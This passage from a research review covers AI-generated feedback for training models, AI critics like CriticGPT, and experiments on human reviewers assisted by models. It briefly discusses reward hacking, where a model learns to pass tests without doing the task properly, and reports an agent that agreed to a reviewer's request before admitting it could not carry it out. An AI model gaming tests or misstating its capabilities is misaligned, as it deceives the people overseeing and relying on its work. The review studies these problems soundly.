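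Lee, Phatale and colleagues made that comparison at Google. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Most of the AI labels came from the largest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators ranked the results without ties, so 50% means that they preferred each equally often.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
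| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with a labeller as small as the writer, preferred to the starting model | 68% | not tested |
| RLAIF without a reward model, preferred to the starting model | 74% | 66% |

For harmless dialogue, the evaluators rated each answer separately and judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

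These are good results, but the tasks required little specialist knowledge. A judge can check a summary of a Reddit post using only the post itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI labels would match an accountant's on tax questions or a doctor's on medical ones.

The largest model's labels agreed with human preferences on 78% of the summary pairs, while people agreed with each other on an estimated 73 to 77% of the dataset. This comparison favors the model, because the 78% comes from pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. The smallest model agreed with people on only 63% of these pairs. Even so, the writer trained on its labels scored 68%, against 71% for the writer trained on the largest model's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant.

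In the usual procedure, the reward model learns from the starting model's outputs, so it becomes out of date as training changes the writer. *Direct RLAIF* addresses this by removing the reward model and having the judge rate each new output from 1 to 10 during training. The program averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, and rescales the result to between −1 and 1. For example, if the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the score before rescaling is 7.7. In 60% of comparisons, evaluators preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from the version with a reward model and an equally small labeller.

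This advantage is a little surprising, because judges are usually less reliable when they see only one answer. In *The Fellowship of the LLMs* by Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024), GPT-4o's agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.25 when it scored answers separately and 0.38 when it scored them together. In the Google experiment, the benefit of judging up-to-date outputs may have outweighed the lower reliability.

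### Feedback or just a stronger model?

Many open-source projects that used RLAIF had a hidden advantage because GPT-3.5 wrote the fine-tuning examples while GPT-4, a stronger model, gave the feedback. Sharma and colleagues tested what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the examples instead.

In one study, researchers trained several open models on the same set of instructions. In one arrangement, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. In the other, it imitated GPT-4's answers to all the instructions. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with an older model's answers.

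For most models, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better for all of them. When GPT-4 both wrote the fine-tuning examples and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

Part of the explanation is that preferences can only reinforce answers that appear in the pairs. Sharma and colleagues simulated a task with 100 possible answers, in which the strong model's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the weak writer's around the 40th. Imitating the strong model worked better than learning from preferences between the weak writer's answers, because those pairs contained no really good answers. Likewise, if neither sampled answer says that an ambulance call in Japan is free, even a well-informed judge can only reward the less misleading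 one.

No people checked the results, and the same model gave the feedback and did the evaluation. This should have helped the models trained on its feedback, so their failure to win is more striking. However, it may also have helped the models that imitated GPT-4, if GPT-4 favours text that resembles its own. Arif and colleagues report some evidence of such a bias. In 80 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13b, another chatbot, GPT-4o chose GPT-3.5's answer 50 times, while two judges from Google's Gemma family each chose it 34 times. But two Llama judges chose it 54 and 57 times, so a preference for a judge's own model family can't fully explain the results.

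RLAIF can improve a writer even when the labeller is no stronger than the model the writer started from. Lee, Phatale and colleagues used that starting model as the judge when they tested direct RLAIF on helpful dialogue, and people preferred the trained writer 66% of the time. This case is more relevant to a company training the strongest model available, because it has no stronger one to imitate.

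### Checklists, rubrics and tests

A judge can also answer specific questions about an output instead of making one overall choice. *Applying RLAIF for Code Generation with API-usage in Lightweight LLMs* (Dutta, Mahinder and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train GPT-2-large, a model with 780 million parameters. Its task was to write short Python programs that load and run other AI models through an API, the set of commands that software offers to other programs. Running thousands of these programs during training would have been too expensive, so GPT-3.5 answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the imports were correct and whether every variable was defined.

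Each program's score was the share of questions answered yes. For each instruction, the researchers generated two programs, labelled the higher-scoring one as accepted and the other as rejected, and trained a reward model on the pairs. After reinforcement learning, 27.9% of the writer's programs ran successfully, up from 23.4%. A model nine times as large, trained only by imitation, reached 26.9%.

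The share of correct API calls rose much less, from 73.0% to 73.6%. The feedback therefore seems to have reduced careless mistakes more than it improved the writer's choice of API. In one example, the two models trained only by imitation used an undefined variable, while the model trained on AI feedback defined it first. The researchers evaluated the programs by running them, although a program that runs can still do the wrong task, and by comparing them with reference scripts. They report no human ratings.

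The eight questions are a simple *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge checks individually. A score built from the answers is a *rubric reward*. Rubrics make it easier for people to see why an output scored well, and let them correct a bad criterion. But a plain count treats all criteria as equally important. A program whose only fault is an undefined variable scores 7/8 even if it can't run, while a working program with two minor faults scores 6/8. A developer can avoid this by giving the criteria different weights or setting the score to zero for certain failures.

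A rubric makes up for a gap in the judge's knowledge only if it contains the missing fact. If the question is who pays for ambulances in Japan, the criterion "The answer is factually accurate" doesn't help a judge that lacks the fact, while "The answer says that the call is free" supplies it, much as a reference answer would. Someone has to know the fact to write that criterion, and a model that drafts rubrics may put its own errors into them. The judge also has to apply the criterion even when it contradicts the answer the judge would have given, which some judges in the benchmark tests failed to do with reference answers.

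For some tasks, a program can assign the reward without a model's judgement. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the program might check the final answer to a maths problem or run the writer's code. In the 2026 version of their survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal credit this method with significant improvements in step-by-step reasoning. They still describe RLHF as dominant for *alignment* (making models behave as people intend), and they list verifier-guided training and hybrid methods as emerging directions. Their survey covers published methods, so it can't show how much of the preference data at the largest laboratories now comes from models.

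A developer who combines tests with a rubric has to decide how each affects the reward. Suppose tests check whether a code change works, and a rubric checks whether it is easy to read. If the reward is the average of the two scores, the writer can earn half the maximum reward with a readable change that fails its tests, the same as with a working change that meets none of the readability criteria. If a failed test sets the reward to zero, the rubric affects the reward only for changes that pass.

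That rule increases reliance on the tests. A writer may learn to pass them without doing the task properly. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which Srivastava and Aggarwal describe as a persistent problem. A rubric could include a check for whether the code handles cases that the tests omit, but the judge would again have to identify which cases matter.

### Training a reviewer to write comments

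Most of these experiments trained writers, but in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to write code review comments. They used 176,616 cases from public GitHub projects, each with the submitted code, a human reviewer's comment and the revised code. They first trained CodeLlama-7B, an open model for code, to imitate the reviewers' comments.

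Training a model to imitate human reviewers' comments penalizes it for making the same point in different words. For example, if a human reviewer asks the writer to move a variable's declaration outside a loop, the model might suggest setting up the variable before the loop, which is equally useful. A comment can also be true but unhelpful, such as one that calls the code unnecessarily complex without suggesting how to simplify it.

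The researchers therefore tested two types of reward. One measured how close the model's comment was in meaning to the human reviewer's. For the other, a second model edited the code according to the comment, and a program measured how closely the edits matched the actual revision. A version of the edit-based reward worked best. It raised the median BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording with the human comment, from 7.05 to 8.67 out of 100.

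OpenAI's o3-mini then judged which comments were more useful. In 1,000 comparisons, it preferred comments from the model trained with reinforcement learning 70% of the time and those from the imitation-only model 25% of the time. The researchers also judged 100 pairs by hand and agreed with o3-mini on 76% (kappa 0.62). These results reasonably support the claim that reinforcement learning made the comments more useful, but they don't measure how many errors the critic finds.

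The rewards treat the human reviewer's comment, or the revision it led to, as the right answer. If the critic points out a real bug that the reviewer missed, the resulting edits won't match the revision, and the comment may receive a low reward. Every training case also contains a comment, so the critic never practises approving sound code. It could raise many false alarms in real projects, where many changes need no correction.

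In this design too, the human reviewer may have known the whole project, whereas the model writes its comment from the diff. If the reviewer asked for a change because of a convention in another file, the model can earn the full reward only by guessing that convention. Rewarding such guesses could encourage confident comments that lack evidence, although the study doesn't measure this.

### Training critics on several models' feedback

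OpenAI's CriticGPT learned from human feedback to criticize code. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced most of that human work with models. Four models criticized 32,100 answers to a wide range of questions, listing the location, nature and severity of each flaw and suggesting a correction. They worked separately because, in preliminary tests, reading other critiques easily influenced them. GPT-4 sorted their criticisms into seven quality categories, removed or corrected the bad ones, and merged the rest into a single critique for each answer. A model with 7 billion parameters then learned to imitate the merged critiques.

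For the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers used GPT-4's assessments to pair better critiques with worse ones. To check each pair, they had four small models each revise the original answer eight times with each critique. They kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions. A program checked whether revised answers to maths problems were right, and a reward model scored the revisions on other tasks.

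| Training stage | Identifying correct and incorrect answers (F1) | Quality of written critiques, as rated by GPT-4 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7 | 3.7 |
| After imitation | 75.2 | 5.7 |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 75.7 | 6.1 |

GPT-4 itself scored 78.8 on the F1 test. Nearly all of the improvement in F1 came from imitation, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that a strong model's examples can account for most of the benefit. Reinforcement learning improved the written critiques, but when the researchers skipped the revision check, reinforcement learning lowered the critiques' quality to 4.8. That was below the level reached by imitation alone, so training on poor feedback can leave a critic worse than if it had received no further training.

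Removing the reference responses from the main training data lowered the critique-quality score from 5.71 to 5.21. Using several critics instead of one had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the merged critiques scored 5.17, while one trained on GPT-4's critiques alone scored 5.07.

People defined the quality categories and assigned their severity scores, but they did not label the preference pairs. The F1 test compares the critic's verdicts with known answers. GPT-4 scored critique quality, using human-written critiques as references.

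GPT-4 wrote the reference responses for everything except maths and code, assessed the critiques and merged them. If it was wrong about a fact, it could classify another model's correct objection as an error and delete it. Lan and colleagues warn that a critic learns the flaws in the critiques it is trained on. Their exact answer checks offer some protection on maths problems, but a reward model that made the same mistake as GPT-4 would offer none on a question about Japanese ambulances.

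### Random errors and shared false beliefs

The smallest labeller in the Google experiment disagreed with people on more than a third of summary pairs, yet its labels were almost as useful for training as the largest model's. One likely reason is that many of its mistakes were in different directions and cancelled out. Mistakes caused by a false belief don't cancel out, because they are all in the same direction.

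Suppose *N* labels compare answers A and B to the ambulance question, and each independently favours A, the right answer, with probability *p*. The observed share of labels for A typically differs from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), so a hundred times as many labels make this random error ten times smaller.

The table compares a careless judge, which correctly assumes that the call is free but often makes mistakes, with a misinformed judge, which assumes that the call costs money. Each range extends two standard errors above and below the estimate.

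| Number of labels | Labels for the right answer, careless judge (*p* = 0.6) | Labels for the right answer, misinformed judge (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50–70% | 4–16% |
| 10,000 | 59–61% | 9.4–10.6% |

With 100 labels from the careless judge, the majority favours the right answer about 98% of the time. More labels from the misinformed judge only make the reward model more certain of the wrong answer. In general, if *b* is the error common to all labels and *s* is the random variation in a single label, the average of *N* labels has an expected squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*N*. Collecting more labels reduces only the second term.

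Training can then make the writer get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. If 90% of the labels favour the wrong answer, the reward model learns to score it 2.2 points higher than the right one. Suppose the writer originally gave the right answer 90% of the time. Under the ideal formula above, training reduces that to 50% at *β* = 1 and 10% at *β* = 0.5.

These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate the size of the effect in practice, because a real reward model learns from many subjects at once and training rarely reaches the ideal solution. None of the training studies described here planted a false belief in the judge and measured how often the writer repeated it. Lee, Phatale and colleagues warn, however, that biases can pass from the labelling model into its preferences, and that training may amplify them.

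Judges from other companies may make the same error, and so may human labellers. Labellers who live where ambulances charge a fee may assume that ambulances in Japan do too, and hiring more of these labellers would not correct the error unless they checked a source.

Training records may not show the problem. The average reward rises as the writer repeats the false claim, and an evaluator with the same belief will report that the writer has improved.

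### What people still supply

AI feedback reduces the number of labels that people have to produce, but people still write the principles behind those labels. In the API study, they wrote eight questions, and GPT-3.5 applied them to every program. A badly written principle therefore affects every label. For example, "prefer answers that warn the user about costs" would favour the wrong answer about ambulances and could do the same on many other subjects.

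More detailed instructions don't always produce better labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that replacing a basic instruction with a detailed one raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries, but lowered it from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpful dialogue. They suggest that summaries benefited because judging them is more complex.

People can also audit the labels, but a random sample can easily miss a rare false belief. If one label in a thousand depends on a particular false belief, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including such a label. Auditors are more likely to find the belief if they deliberately cover subjects such as tax, medicine and emergency services.

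Auditors can also ask the writer factual questions before and after training and check the answers that changed. If the writer used to say the call was free and now says it costs money, the training data probably contains the error. The auditors need access to sources, since they may share the judge's false belief.

The most direct way to fill a knowledge gap is to supply a reference, such as an exact answer to a maths problem, a passage from an official source or an expert's correction. Lee, Phatale and colleagues recommend that trained human experts following strict policies should remain the gold standard for preference labels in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

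Experts could concentrate on subjects where the judge lacks the facts, and leave comparisons of style and clarity to a model. It is uncertain whether this would work in practice. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that combining human and AI labels worked no better than using human labels alone, although they expect that other ways of combining them could help.

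## Experiments with human reviewers assisted by a model

A person usually reads a critic's comments and decides what to do about the output. The person may find more errors this way than they would alone, because the comments point out errors they overlook or don't know enough to recognize. They may also find no more, if they read the comments and stop looking for other errors. Researchers can tell which happens by having some people review with a critic's help and others without it.

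### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, using summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One story has a king called "Minecraft Steve". Its summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, but according to a critique, the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

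People who saw the critic's comments reported about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and people with help found the intended flaw in these 50% more often. Most of the flaws they reported came from the critic's comments, about as many as unaided people found in total. They contributed only about half as many of their own as unaided people did, but the comments may have included some flaws they would otherwise have found themselves.

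The source texts were mostly short, so people could check each of the critic's comments against the original. The critic helped them notice things in the text, and they rarely needed outside knowledge to see that a comment was right.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Paid contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers supplied the feedback used to train CriticGPT.

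The contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in review. OpenAI asked them to run an existing critic on the altered code three times and check that it missed each bug at least once. Because the bugs were known, a contractor could see whether a critique had found them. Without a known bug to look for, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

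Each contractor then rated several critiques of the altered code, recording whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed another serious problem, invented a problem or made trivial complaints, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

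A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search. A program makes the critic start a comment by highlighting a passage of the code, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

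reward model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

Suppose one candidate critique highlights two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another highlights five and has a score of 0.7. With a length modifier of 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the program picks the shorter critique. With a modifier of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, and it picks the longer. A developer can therefore choose how many false alarms to accept without retraining the critic. The researchers didn't know which setting would help human raters most.

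### The critic, the contractors and both together

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural errors, which a contractor had noticed earlier in ChatGPT's code. Other contractors compared critiques without knowing their source. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on natural errors and in more than 80% on inserted bugs. The natural errors were easier for people, since someone had already caught each of them.

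CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes over a typical answer. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. McAleese and colleagues looked through their reviews and gave three reasons for the misses, starting with the most important:

1. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments.
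2. They sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to spot.

A critic can help with the second problem if its comment contains the missing knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, as `/safedir2` would. A programmer who had never thought of this could confirm it in a minute. In the same critique, CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't mentioned writing to them.

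In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Because the contractors mostly filtered the model's comments, their critiques contained fewer false alarms and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of unaided contractors.

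These results are from 2024, and the code was short. Answers in the training data averaged under 400 tokens, and the critic couldn't open other files, so the tests left out errors that depend on the rest of a project, where a reviewer's knowledge gaps matter most. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural errors, and harder for people to find, so the results on them don't show how often a critic would catch a model's own mistakes. The study also didn't investigate bugs that involve many lines at once, as real bugs may.

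In an experiment in the paper's appendix, critiques made no significant difference to how often contractors picked the correct solution to a hard programming contest problem. The contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose and could not run the code. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find working solutions, but the critic, an early version without the search, got only one attempt at each critique. It couldn't spot the bugs, so its critiques gave the contractors little help.

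### Answers already rated flawless

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

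The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a sample that the critic had not filtered, so the difference doesn't show that the critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers have a serious fault that any second reader would notice. If the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60 faulty ones, then 24% of the flagged answers are faulty. A second reading of all 1,000 would have found the same 60, so the critic would have left the reader 750 fewer answers to check but revealed no extra faults.

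The researchers could have measured how much the critiques helped by giving the flagged answers to two groups of contractors and showing the critiques to only one. The 24% figure is still useful as a rough measure of precision. About three in four of the critic's flags didn't lead to a substantially lower rating, although some of those may have identified minor faults.

### Checking facts with a model that searches

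A reviewer often has to look outside the text to check factual claims. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a model's help with this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The fact-checking model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times and answers with the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

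The human raters were recruited from an online platform, were not professional fact-checkers, and could search the web themselves. The researchers accepted the model's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people.

| Who decides | Correct verdicts on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
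| Model alone | 87.7% |
| Model, with people deciding the 280 least confident cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the model's evidence | 91.3% |

The combination worked because people did better than the model on the 280 sentences it was unsure about, judging 71.3% of them correctly compared with the model's 60.5%. But the figures imply that the model gave about 236 wrong verdicts, and only about 111 of them were on those 280 sentences. The other 125 or so were on sentences that the model was more confident about, which people never saw.

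Jain and colleagues then varied what the model showed the raters. Search results and quotations, without the model's reasoning or verdict, were the only form of help that significantly improved average accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the model's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

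Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the model was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This is *over-reliance*, in which people follow a model's verdict when they would have done better without it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model, which could remove the benefit of having them. Showing raters arguments for both verdicts avoided over-reliance, but didn't improve their accuracy. These arguments were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and raters may have ignored them.

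In a later round with the same pool of raters, individuals working unaided were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped individual raters significantly on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. One plausible explanation is that practised raters had learned to find the useful pages themselves.

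This also makes the 91.3% in the table harder to interpret. The group that saw the evidence could include people from earlier rounds, while the 89.3% comes from unaided raters in the first round. In the later round, the combination reached 90.3% with unaided raters who had practice, so some of the apparent benefit of evidence may have come from practice. The researchers also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences, which may make the combination look slightly better than it would on new ones.

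### Feedback to peer reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. The researchers randomly chose about half of 44,831 peer reviews to receive a model's feedback. The trial shows how people respond when a model comments on their reviewing, but it didn't test the review of model output, because the research papers under review were not necessarily written by models.

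The system consisted of five instances of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, it could reply with comments that only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see. It prompted reviewers to add detail to vague criticisms, pointed them to parts of the paper that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones. Reviewers were free to ignore the comments.

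Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the feedback, because the system sent nothing to 2,692 reviews that it rated as good enough already. Another 829 got no feedback because the system's comments failed its own quality checks. Reviewers updated at least 22.4% of all the selected reviews, more than twice the control group's share.

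Being selected for feedback made reviews about 14 words longer on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the updated reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with the papers' authors. The feedback improved how reviewers explained themselves, but these results don't show that they found more errors in the papers. A system that adds no criticisms of its own could help reviewers find errors only indirectly, for example by prompting them to reread a section they had misunderstood.

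Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review*, worry that inexperienced reviewers may accept a model's suggestions uncritically and lose their own skills over time, but they present no new data. In the ICLR trial, nearly three quarters of the reviews that received feedback stayed essentially the same, so reviewers did not usually just follow the model's suggestions. The trial can't show how carefully the other reviewers checked the suggestions they used.

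The ICLR reviewers had also written a complete review before they saw any feedback, whereas a code reviewer may open a pull request that already has an automated review.

### Developers with a machine review in hand

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on what happens when developers start from a machine's review. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. In another third, they started with a review by GPT-4. In the rest, they started with a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written that review themselves but told the developers it was machine-generated.

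| | Working alone | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Problems reported, planted or not (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

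GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have found about 71%. Instead they found 50%, because they added very few planted problems to GPT-4's list. The 71% estimate is a little high, since GPT-4 may have found the easier problems.

Developers who were given a machine review mostly commented on the lines it had already mentioned, while those working alone commented on a wide variety of lines. GPT-4 missed one planted bug, which made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16, although spotting it requires no knowledge of a particular project.

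Reviews that started from GPT-4's were longer, mostly because they contained more minor points. The developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 reported. Two other developers rated the problems' severity from 1 to 3. The additional problems from GPT-4 averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. The extra comments therefore gave the writer more to read but did not cover more of the serious problems.

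The machine reviews didn't save time either. The differences in time were not statistically significant, but even the complete review showed no sign of speeding up the work. Tufano and colleagues suggest that the developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. If so, the developers may have over-relied on the reviews even while checking the comments carefully, because they didn't look for what the reviews had left out. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of developers' everyday work, also found no conclusive evidence of time savings.

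With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-4 also worked from a one-sentence prompt, and a current model would probably find more than 42% of the problems. Still, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark study of code review agents, cites a controlled experiment with the same findings as a reason not to trust machine reviews too much.

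*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One provided a review at the start, and the other answered questions when asked. Developers generally preferred to get the review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This result doesn't show which tool helped them find more errors.

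Knowing that a model wrote the code could also change how people review it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as the work of an invented AI tool. Reviewers gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent more time on it. Such a label doesn't mark any particular line as faulty, so it may not narrow attention the way a machine review does.

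### When help replaces the person's own search

A simple formula describes how a machine review can help and harm at once. Let *m* be the share of errors that the machine reports, and *h* the share that the person would find alone. After reading the machine's review, the person searches less thoroughly and finds the remaining errors at only a fraction *s* of their usual rate. If they accept all of the machine's correct reports, the share of errors that the pair finds is

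*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s* × *h*

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, *m* was about 0.42 and *h* about 0.5, and the pair found about half of the problems. This gives an *s* of about 0.28, so the developers found the problems the machine had missed at little more than a quarter of their usual rate. The figure is rough, because it mixes averages with medians and assumes that these problems were no harder than the others. But it shows how useful help can leave the total unchanged, because the developers stopped finding about as many problems as the machine found.

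When a knowledge gap keeps the machine from recognizing certain errors, *m* is 0, and the formula predicts that the pair finds only *s* × *h* of them. With the same values, a person who would have found 50% of these errors alone finds 14% with the machine. For example, a colleague who knows about a customer's old file format may never think of it if they start from a list of comments about variable names and error handling. None of these experiments measured this effect directly, and Tufano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that needed no specialist knowledge.

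Help is most useful in the opposite case, when the model supplies the missing fact and the person can confirm it. CriticGPT's comment about `/safedir` is a good example because it explains how the check fails, so the programmer can verify the failure. A quotation from an official page would likewise let a reviewer check the ambulance claim. A bare verdict of "supported" or "refuted" gives the person nothing to check, and if the model repeats the writer's error, the verdict may persuade a doubtful reviewer to drop a correct objection.

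Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before reading the machine's, as the ICLR reviewers did. This should keep *s* close to 1, but it saves no time, because the person still has to read everything. This order makes the most sense when the person has information about the project that the machine lacks. Someone reviewing code that uses an unfamiliar library loses less by reading the machine's evidence first, because they would have found few of the errors on their own.

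## Records of code review in working projects and firms

The developers in the planted-bug experiments reviewed code that researchers had prepared, so the researchers could count the errors everyone missed. Records from working projects cover far more changes, all of them real and made by people with deadlines, but nobody has a list of the errors they contain. Researchers have to judge the reviewers by what happened next, such as whether someone replied, edited the code or merged the change.

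### What people and agents comment on

For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source GitHub projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation starts with a comment on particular lines of a pull request. Sixteen automated reviewers, such as Copilot and CodeRabbit, started 56% of the conversations. The researchers call these reviewers agents because they can plan a review and work with the project's development tools.

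| Who started the review | Human-written code | Agent-written code |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 116,874 | 6,519 |
| An agent | 154,469 | 928 |

In 872 of the 928 conversations where an agent reviewed agent-written code, the agent had written the code itself. In the other 56, one agent reviewed another's code, but 56 conversations are too few to show whether another company's model reviews code better than the model that wrote it. The "human-written" column probably includes a lot of model-written code, because GitHub doesn't record whether someone used a model before posting under their own name.

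Over 95% of the agents' opening comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked about tests and the reasons for a change. Questions and requests for clarification made up 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. One reviewer asked why a change removed a test credential, and another pointed the writer to an existing file that showed how to set up a batch release. A model sorted the comments into these types, and its labels agreed well with a researcher's on a sample (kappa 0.85).

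Reviewers ask questions to learn what they don't know about the code, but agents rarely did. In 88% of their comments on human-written code, agents named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31% of people's comments. An agent that doesn't know why the code is written a certain way will therefore often propose a change anyway, and the writer then has to explain why the change is wrong.

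Conversations averaged about two comments when people reviewed agent-written code, 11.8% more than the 1.76 when they reviewed human-written code. The extra comments weren't always about the code. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some edits to a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said it couldn't create pull requests, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so first.

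### Adoption rate as a measure

The *adoption rate* is the share of a reviewer's suggested changes that end up in the code. Zhong and colleagues calculated it for suggestions that included replacement code, which GitHub lets the writer apply directly. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit in the same pull request changed the line it addressed, the new line was closer to the suggestion than to the original, nobody undid the edit, and the project merged the pull request.

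To measure closeness, they divided the number of terms two pieces of code share by the number of terms in the longer one. Suppose the original line is `return total / count`, which fails when `count` is zero, and the reviewer suggests `return total / max(count, 1)`. If the writer instead commits `return total / count if count else 0`, the new line has six distinct terms, ignoring symbols. It shares three with the suggestion and three with the original, so both similarities are 0.5. The suggestion counts as not adopted, even though the reviewer found a real bug and the writer fixed it.

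| Subject of the suggestion | People's suggestions adopted | Agents' suggestions adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the project, such as a renamed class | 75.8% of 2,038 | Too few to measure |
| Improvements | 59.2% of 20,166 | 16.8% of 53,501 |
| Defects | 53.7% of 616 | 16.7% of 33,019 |
| All suggestions | 56.5% of 25,673 | 16.6% of 88,011 |

People's suggestions did best where they supplied knowledge of the project, which agents rarely offered.

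About the same number of suggestions from people and agents ended up in the code, roughly 14,500 from people and 14,600 from agents. Agents made over three times as many suggestions, but only 16.6% of theirs were adopted, compared with 56.5% of those from people. About 11,000 suggestions from people and 73,000 from agents did not end up in the code, and developers had to spend time on them or learn to ignore them.

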